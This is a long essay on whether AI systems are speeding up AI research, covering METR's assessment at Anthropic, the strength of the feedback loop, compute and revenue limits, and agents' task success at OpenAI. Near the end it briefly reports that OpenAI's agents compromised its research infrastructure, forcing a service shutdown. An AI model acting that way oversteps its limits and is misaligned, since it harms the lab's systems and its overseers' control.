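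A second way to estimate e, used by Cunningham and colleagues, is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems by a measure of how much more useful those systems become with each ECI point, compared with running more of them. Older studies put this measure between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers for e to reach 15 percent. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but if it is still small, e is well below the threshold.

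The main calculation also leaves out the loop in Eth and Davidson's toy model, in which better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Including it would add to the total strength, which could then be enough for AI research to accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is weak at present, based on a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but they made almost no further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

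### What METR found at Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues had to work from public figures, but METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

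METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judges overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

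*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would make the 1.9 estimate less credible and the second would make it more credible, but the public evidence doesn't show which is right.

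METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone has raised the pace about 1.7-fold. METR thinks other factors had a large influence when the acceleration began in late 2025. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

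Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration and its analysis of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to take the 80 percent figure on trust as an expert guess, although public evidence supports the benchmark trend.

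Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. This agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both estimates rely on Anthropic's data.

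### Other explanations for the faster pace

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, suggests that Anthropic's scores may have jumped earlier in 2026 because the company had been behind on the ECI and caught up. Anthropic might also have made an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Such an increase brings forward progress that would have come later, and a company can't repeat it every few months. METR later studied a longer period and looked at the compute figures, which makes the compute explanation less likely, but catching up could still account for some of the gap between 1.9 and 1.4.

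Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to METR's 80 percent figure. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and experiment compute both rise fourfold, so does progress. The extra labour alone would have raised progress only 2.1-fold, so labour accounts for 55 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Applying that split to METR's 80 percent gives AI labour a 44 percent share, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

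Self-sustaining acceleration has to continue when compute stops growing, so the extra compute has to count as an outside input here. That holds even if AI can fairly be said to have caused the whole acceleration, since the company would not have bought the compute without it.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

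Progress comes from better software and more training compute, and AI has sped up only the software improvements. Suppose each had been contributing one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double the total while compute still contributes one unit, software has to contribute three, a threefold speed-up. Cotra's range for the software speed-up is about two- to threefold.

Finding better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments hasn't sped up, the pace of progress rises only with the square root of labour. Making software progress two to three times faster then takes four to nine times as much labour.

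Finally, faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months, maintaining the higher pace takes more labour than it did at the start, so Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold. This is equivalent to giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, rather than hiring ten times as many people, who would get in one another's way. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about twelvefold from their internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate.

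The steps follow from the assumptions, but squaring the speed-up magnifies any error in it. The table applies the first two steps to several of METR's figures, assuming that software and training compute previously contributed equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall pace | Software pace | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
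| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.8 times | 4.6 times | 21 times |

METR's evidence is therefore compatible with anything from a small uplift to a huge one. Tadepalli's objection also applies here, since the 7.8 in the table would fall to 3.9 if compute for experiments grew to twice what it would otherwise have been. The staff reports add little support, given METR's earlier doubts about surveys of this kind. Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than ten.

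Even a tenfold uplift would not by itself meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the research effort. Over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, this is a gain of 7 percent per point, roughly half of what is needed. The internal models behind the estimate are newer than Opus 4.8 and presumably score higher, so the gain per point would be even smaller, unless most of the uplift came with the last few points.

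### Naam's estimate of a much weaker loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, uses Cunningham and colleagues' model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) to estimate that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, but argues that impressive benchmark results have sharply diminishing returns, that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing down.

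If the loop has to be 5 to 10 times stronger, as Naam estimates, its strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. With the values of r and c that Cunningham and colleagues assume, each ECI point then adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort, and 16 points would have raised it by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6. This isn't absurd, since the uplifts in METR's survey of technical workers correspond to an overlapping range of 1.1 to 2.2 percent per point (last column of the uplift table).

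Naam and Cotra disagree partly because of timing. Naam's essay, published on September 27, relied in part on there being no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment came out almost six weeks later, and its 1.9 figure is such a sign. A sceptic writing after November would have to explain that figure, although Naam could reply that it covers one company and well-specified tasks, and that it falls to 1.4 when other developers are included.

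Naam and Cotra also measure different things. Naam estimates how much each further gain in capability adds to research, while Cotra estimates how much AI has added in total so far. A large total can build up over many ECI points even if each one adds little. Both writers say they are very uncertain, and Naam says better data are needed.

### Doubling the pace without sustaining it

In the model that produced the threshold, a loop too weak to reach it can still speed up progress. Suppose the loop has a strength of 0.5, and new chips and staff would bring a 1 percent improvement on their own. That improvement leads to another 0.5 percent, which leads to 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. As long as the number of chips and staff keeps growing at the usual rate, progress settles at twice its old pace. If that growth stops, progress slows down.

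For any strength below one, the pace eventually settles at 1/(1 − strength) times what it would be without the loop.

| Strength of the loop | Research effort added per ECI point | Eventual pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 3% | 1.25 times |
| 0.47 | 7% | 1.9 times |
| 0.56 | 9% | 2.3 times |
| 0.9 | 14% | 10 times |
| 1 or more | 15% or more | never settles |

If Anthropic's pace has settled and AI caused all of the change, METR's estimate of 1.9 implies a loop strength of about 0.47. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 gives 0.33 to 0.64, and the all-developer figure of 1.4 gives 0.29. All are above Naam's range and below one. These results are the best reason to think that Naam's estimate was too low but that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

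But nobody knows whether the pace has settled. If the loop has already passed a strength of one, the pace would go through 1.9 on its way up, and a single year's average would look the same as if it had settled there. A one-time improvement could also have raised the pace temporarily. Suppose AI suddenly multiplied research effort by four and then got no better at research. If r is 1 and doubling the effort doubles monthly progress, algorithms would at first improve four times as fast, but the easy improvements would also be used up four times as fast. The pace would be only a third above its old level after a year, and only 9 percent above after two. The uplift from AI has to keep growing for the pace to stay higher.

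Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for a related reason. AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. By Amdahl's law, the gains will stop once the parts that AI can't improve take up almost all of the cost. Some parts, such as kernels, also have limited room for improvement. A spurt could also raise benchmark scores without much effect on messier work.

Mowshowitz says that with only the public models, one could argue that scores jumped once at Mythos Preview and otherwise rose at the old rate, which would look like a spurt. The unreleased models make this reading hard to defend because they continue the faster trend. They are some evidence against a single jump, but there are too few of them to show whether the trend is steady or still getting steeper.

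Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The extrapolation assumes that each gain in capability speeds up research more than using up easy ideas slows it down, which means that r × e × c exceeds one. The doubled pace shows that the loop has become important, but not that it meets this condition.

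Anthropic's own warning level doesn't test this either. Its safety policy defines a "dramatic acceleration" as overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. A company could reach that rate with a loop of strength 0.5. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it might reach this level imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A doubling is still a sensible trigger for caution because it halves the time developers and regulators have to react to each advance, whatever is driving it.

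### The time it takes to go round the loop

The condition determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates also depends on how long each cycle of the loop takes. Cunningham and colleagues' equations set this delay to zero, so a better algorithm immediately makes the AI researchers more capable. In practice, somebody first has to train and test a new model.

The philosopher Toby Ord examines the delay, which he calls the generation time, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In many economic models, a strong enough loop sends capability to infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this is harder to achieve than those models suggest, because the generation time must rapidly approach zero. In a neglected middle case, capability grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity.

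Suppose each generation takes six months, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16. After two years capability has risen 1,024-fold. This growth is faster than exponential because each generation multiplies capability by a larger factor than the last. But only two generations fit into a year, so capability is finite at any given time. Infinitely many generations can fit into a limited time only if the intervals shrink quickly enough, as in the early essay by Yudkowsky where each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last.

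The total time stays finite only if the intervals between generations shrink towards zero quickly enough. Suppose the generations take 6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 months and so on, so that each takes six months divided by its number in the sequence. The first ten generations take about 18 months and the first hundred about 31 months, but with enough generations the total exceeds any number of years.

A developer can shorten a generation by training for less time or by improving a finished model without retraining it, as Eth and Davidson suggest, but both methods have limits. If every new generation needs at least a week of training and testing, capability can't become infinite in finite time. This rules out an intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense, but not in the ordinary one, since a large improvement every week would still be far faster than anything people have experienced. Burtsev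 makes a similar point about slow development cycles, and both points suggest that a strong loop might be hard to distinguish from a weak one for several generations.

### Measurements that would settle the question

The most useful thing to measure is e, the extra research effort from one more ECI point. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested a method that could measure it. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

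Because the pilot compares two models rather than AI with no AI, its result can be applied directly to the condition. If research as a whole sped up 1.8-fold, the loop would pass the 15 percent threshold provided the two models were less than about four ECI points apart. But making one program faster is an easily checked task, the kind that suits AI best, and the participants didn't have to compete for chips or choose what to work on. A convincing trial would use whole research projects, and METR would have to repeat it with each new model to see whether e is rising.

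The ECI may become a less reliable measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. If the meaning of a point on the scale changes from year to year, the estimates of both c and e will drift.

Measuring the return to research requires data that only AI companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving. They also ask how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments, data and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A company could publish growth rates and percentages without revealing its methods, so Anthropic's reason for the redactions is weaker for these figures.

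Knowing how far labour can make up for a shortage of experiments would also help, since Cotra and Tadepalli both had to assume an answer. The best test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute, but this is expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be a survey in which a company could ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

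The most direct test would be for a company to give one team a fixed number of people and chips for a year, let it use every improved model it produced, and record how long each successive ECI point took. Equal intervals would mean steady exponential progress, and shrinking intervals would mean that the loop was accelerating by itself. If the intervals got longer, the team's research would still depend on a growing supply of chips and staff.

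## Whether computing power and money will hold the loop back

AI research depends on chips because nobody can tell whether a new way of training a model will work without trying it. That takes experiment compute, the computing power spent on testing ideas. Tadepalli points out that researchers need chips to learn which of their ideas are good, and that chips are useless without researchers. If AI multiplies research labour by 100 while the stock of chips stays the same, progress depends on how far extra thought can make up for the shortage of experiments.

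Some models of the loop leave out shortages of computing power for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, works out when AI can replace human thinking but leaves these shortages to later research.

### How far thought can replace experiments

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, which also appears in the weak-links models, to measure how readily a company shifts between researchers and computing when their relative price changes. If researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, and the company then uses 2 percent more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If the company needs the two in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, the elasticity is zero.

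Let L be research labour, E experiment compute and σ the elasticity. If the two inputs weigh equally, research effort R is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes R = √(L × E).

Suppose L and E both start at 1, and AI raises L to 100 while E stays the same. If σ is 1, research effort (R) rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and R is 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 1.98. Adding more labour shrinks only the 0.005, so research effort can never pass 2 while E stays at 1.

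| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

An elasticity below 1 always implies a ceiling, but the ceiling can be far off. At 0.9, a hundredfold rise in labour has almost the same effect as at 1. A shortage of chips would stop the loop early only if the elasticity were well below 1. Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli used to divide up Anthropic's acceleration, assumes that the elasticity is exactly 1.

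### Opposite answers from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, pay, training compute and the price of renting chips. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of people and computing for the research it wanted to do. Under that assumption, the elasticity can be estimated from how much compute per employee rose as computing became cheaper relative to pay.

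Their first calculation gives an elasticity of 2.58. If that is right, and labour and computing power have equal weight, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise research effort about 35-fold with the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu's second calculation counts experiments instead of raw computing power, in case results from small tests don't carry over to the largest models. They divided research compute by training compute to get the number of nearly full-sized experiments a company could run. With this measure, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

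The answers differ because a unit of computing got much cheaper while a full-sized experiment got more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing throughout. If they wanted computing itself, they were switching to the cheaper input, which suggests that it can replace people. But if they wanted full-sized experiments, they were spending more on them even as their price rose faster than pay, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

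I wouldn't rely on either number, and neither do Whitfill and Wu.

They had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of full-sized experiments constant by assumption. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different ratio for the same company and year, with 90 percent of research compute going to experiments. Using the wrong ratio would matter only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

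The first calculation has its own weakness. Companies bought more computing partly because they found that bigger models worked better, and they might have done so at any price. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89.

Their theoretical result is more solid. If the elasticity is below 1 and the number of chips is fixed, software progress can explode only if algorithmic progress would also accelerate with a fixed human staff. Whitfill and Wu think such acceleration is fairly implausible because ideas would have to get easier to find.

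### Improvements that need a bigger computer

Even a company's existing algorithms may owe much of their value to growing compute. A 2024 study estimated that language models needed 22,000 times less training compute in 2023 than in 2012 to perform equally well. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions that produced this gain.

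Researchers changed parts of a small modern model back to older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computing it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. Even with other researchers' estimates for changes they didn't test, the total reduction was less than a factor of 100.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs at several sizes. Before the transformer, many language models used a design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to 2023 computing budgets, they estimate that the switch to early transformers cut the computing needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data cut it by another factor of 3.7. Measured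 in doublings, these two changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain they could reconstruct.

If training budgets stopped growing, much of what looks like progress in algorithms might stop too. Gundlach and colleagues think algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the period at a very small budget, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years. A shortage of chips could also cause researchers to miss good ideas, because a method that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test.

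But their largest test model had 29 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in GPT-2, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. The study also stops in 2023, before most recent work on models that reason at length. A software explosion would also start from today's very large stock of chips, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that if progress depends on scale, new algorithms may add far more capability at a large fixed budget than at a small one.

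Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect weakens the case for an explosion only slightly. He uses invented numbers to show how to correct for it. Suppose a company trained its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ operations and its best 2026 model with three times as many. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so it concludes that its methods became 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the influence of the bigger budget, it should use its 2026 methods to train a model on the 2025 budget. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the gain is only 2.5-fold.

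With these numbers, the correction would cut the return to research by about a quarter. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, each ECI point would then have to raise research effort by 20 percent, instead of 15 percent, for the loop to accelerate on its own. Davidson expects the real correction to be smaller because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and training budgets don't grow much in that time.

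This is a good defence of the companies' own measurements, but Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate uses the yearly tripling from the 2024 study that Gundlach and colleagues criticise. The defence also doesn't remove the problem of discovery, because a company with a fixed supply of chips can't test a method that works only on a budget ten times larger.

### Kaplan's account from inside Anthropic

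A 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, introduced the earlier rule for dividing compute, which the newer one replaced. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates have typically been too high.

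backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports a clarification that this total includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A reply there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos, to have used more.

If outsiders have overestimated training compute, they have probably underestimated how fast algorithms improve. That would mean that the return to research is higher, and the loop stronger, than Cunningham and colleagues calculated. It would also weaken the argument that recent gains came mainly from bigger training runs.

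Kaplan and Gundlach's team could still both be right. An algorithm can account for most of a model's improvement but help much less when there is less compute. The training figures also leave out the experiments that led to the algorithms, and those experiments may have used far more compute than the final runs. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His account is therefore good evidence that training runs needn't keep growing quickly, but it gives little reason to think research could do without more chips.

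### The loop through revenue and investment

We have so far assumed a fixed stock of chips, but companies with better models can earn or raise the money to buy more. Customers' use of the models can also produce more data.

Cunningham and colleagues extend their acceleration condition to include this economic loop. They add the strength of the research loop to the strength of two ways revenue contributes to progress, by buying compute and data for training and by buying compute for experiments and AI researchers. Progress accelerates if the total exceeds one, so revenue can make up for a research loop that is too weak to accelerate progress on its own.

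Their estimates put the strength of the research loop at 0.56, so money would have to contribute the other 0.44 for the total to reach one. The total passes one if each ECI point raises revenue by about 4.5 percent, assuming that spending on chips follows revenue, that extra training compute is as useful as better algorithms, and that compute accounts for half of research effort. At that rate, a company's revenue would have to double over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8.

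Revenue at leading AI companies has grown faster than superforecasters expected. Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion in combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of that year. But some of the growth came from customers learning to use AI rather than from better models.

For the whole world, the same condition would require economic output to double over those 16 points, which didn't happen. A company can grow this fast only while customers and investors move money to AI from other things. Suppose AI companies spend $1 trillion a year on computing and double it every year, while a world economy of $120 trillion grows by 3 percent a year. Their spending would pass a tenth of world output in under four years and equal all of it in a little over seven. Growth in chips therefore has to slow eventually, unless AI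 makes the whole economy grow much faster.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research helps others. Better software can help engineers design better chips, for instance, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. In this model, growth explodes if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop is strong enough to do so alone.

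In one simple simulation, software research is fully automated, along with just 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. But the six years start only once software research is fully automated, and sceptics doubt both that this will happen and that automation would then spread fast enough.

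In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the condition is that each dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. This order makes sense because a second chip factory needs no new idea. But a factory takes years to build, so the loop most likely to accelerate may also be the slowest to start.

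### Chips, memory and electricity

The world's stock of AI chips has been doubling about every seven months. This growth requires inputs besides money, and some of them are already scarce.

Memory is one possible limit. The market researcher IDC, quoted by Android Authority in December 2026, said that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity, and it expected smartphone prices to rise about 29 percent in 2026. AI companies can get more memory by outbidding phone makers, but taking all the remaining capacity would only double their supply. If memory has to grow in step with chips, that would cover seven months of growth, after which they would have to wait for new factories.

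Outbidding other buyers for electricity is harder, because the power has to reach a particular site. If the computing capacity of the world's chips grew 3.3-fold a year and computation per watt rose 40 percent a year, electricity use would still grow about 2.4-fold a year, or more than 70-fold in five years. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, and local opposition can block a data centre.

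However, a country with plenty of electricity also needs chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

Better AI may also make chips more expensive. Clark describes an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies can earn more from the same computing power with smarter models, so they will pay more for it. If one chip could do the work of a software engineer who costs $75 an hour, companies would bid its rent up towards $75 an hour. Some of the revenue from better models would then go towards higher rents instead of more chips. High prices would encourage manufacturers to expand, but that would take time.

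None of this has obviously slowed research yet, and METR saw no clear bottleneck for Anthropic in the coming year. Shortages of memory and power are more likely to matter over several years, because a loop that still needed 3.3 times as many chips each year would run into them repeatedly.

### Fast growth without a software explosion

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who worked together at Epoch AI, hold a third view. They doubt that better software alone will lead to explosive AI progress, but think that automation across the whole economy may later bring very fast growth. They think AI systems would have to help build chip factories, power stations and everything else the loop needs, as well as write better algorithms.

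Economic theory gives this some support. Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of an economy in which AI can do essentially all work. In these models, automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, reliably raises growth a great deal. Automating research speeds this up, but may not be enough by itself.

Erdil and Barnett have disagreed about when such growth might arrive. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Barnett describes himself and Erdil as the organisation's optimistic and pessimistic extremes. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's estimate at the time as 30 to 35 years or more and Barnett's as 10 to 15. They differed over whether the ability to act independently over long periods is much harder to achieve in AI than specialised intelligence.

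Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has since become less cautious. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. Erdil sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that, within three years, AI will improve itself many times over with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, puts that chance above 50 percent and thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

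Erdil's main reason is that the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence, which seems fair given how little Whitfill and Wu's data could show. But a 10 to 20 percent chance is still large, and Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that either forecast calls for serious planning. The third view also has a difficulty, because if acceleration has to wait for robots, factories and power stations, it depends on many more organisations adopting AI than a software explosion would.

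### Evidence that would decide between them

Companies could measure the effect of scale as Davidson suggests, by training models with each year's methods on the previous year's budget. If most of the gain remained, Gundlach and colleagues' findings would matter less for the future of the loop. Companies could also report how often small experiments correctly predict which idea works best in a full-sized run. If they usually do, Whitfill and Wu's first calculation is closer to the truth, and plentiful AI labour can make a lot of progress on the same chips; otherwise, their second calculation is closer.

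Some of the missing data may become available. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that limits on compute or data may slow software progress, and it makes visibility into automated research its first priority. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic has published a first snapshot and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. A series of such snapshots would show whether the ratio is constant, as Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

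Judging the economic loop requires different evidence, mainly whether revenue keeps up with spending on chips and whether AI starts to speed up the building of factories and power stations. On the second point, Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

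## Whether organisations can absorb faster research

A company with plenty of chips can still waste them if nobody has time to check what its AI systems produce. AI laboratories are better placed than most organisations because their staff know the models well, can use them cheaply and do most of their work on computers. Nearly 98 percent of OpenAI's employees use its coding agent, Codex, up from roughly 40 percent in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*. The figures come from OpenAI, which sells Codex, and they measure how many employees use it, not how much they gain from it.

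### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

In November 2026, OpenAI tried to measure the gain by grouping the tasks its researchers gave to agents according to how long each would take a person. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

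Success still ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for inference code. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. At those rates, a team that assigned one monitoring job for every four inference jobs would see 36 percent of jobs succeed. If it reversed the mix, the rate would rise to 68 percent with the same agents. The change could also lower the rate, because researchers may give harder jobs to agents they have learned to trust.

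How much time AI saves a team depends on its success rate and on how long people spend checking its results. The table shows the average time saved per task at OpenAI's two success rates, assuming that each task takes a person three hours and that a researcher checks every result and redoes the failures from scratch.

| Time to check one result | Saved at 23% success | Saved at 46% success |
|---|---|---|
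| 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 68 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 11 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 60 minutes | loses 19 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 90 minutes | loses 49 minutes | loses 7 minutes |

Doubling the success rate more than quadruples the saving if a check takes half an hour, but if it takes an hour and a half, the team would still be better off without the agents. Real savings may be larger, because a failed attempt can produce something useful and a researcher can often rescue a task with one correction. In September, OpenAI said that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention.

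Checking results is hard even in mathematics, where the standards for a correct answer are unusually clear. On October 6, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. The Rundown AI suggests that a surge in AI research could create a similar checking burden for laboratories.

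OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its compute. If that was the most they would give up, then 60 people with agents are worth about 100 without them, so the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. If labour and compute matter equally, the compute answer implies a factor of about 1.4. Both are well below the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in March. However, the question was hypothetical, and the answers may understate the agents' value if people were reluctant to trade away colleagues or assumed they could fall back on older agents.

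Agents have already relieved some bottlenecks at OpenAI. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Agents have also created new work. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, fell sharply while teams adapted to tighter restrictions. Staff contributions to safety and alignment grew 77 percent between January and September, which OpenAI attributed partly to the aftermath of a July security incident. Some of the time that agents save therefore has to be spent controlling them.

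### Eight times the code

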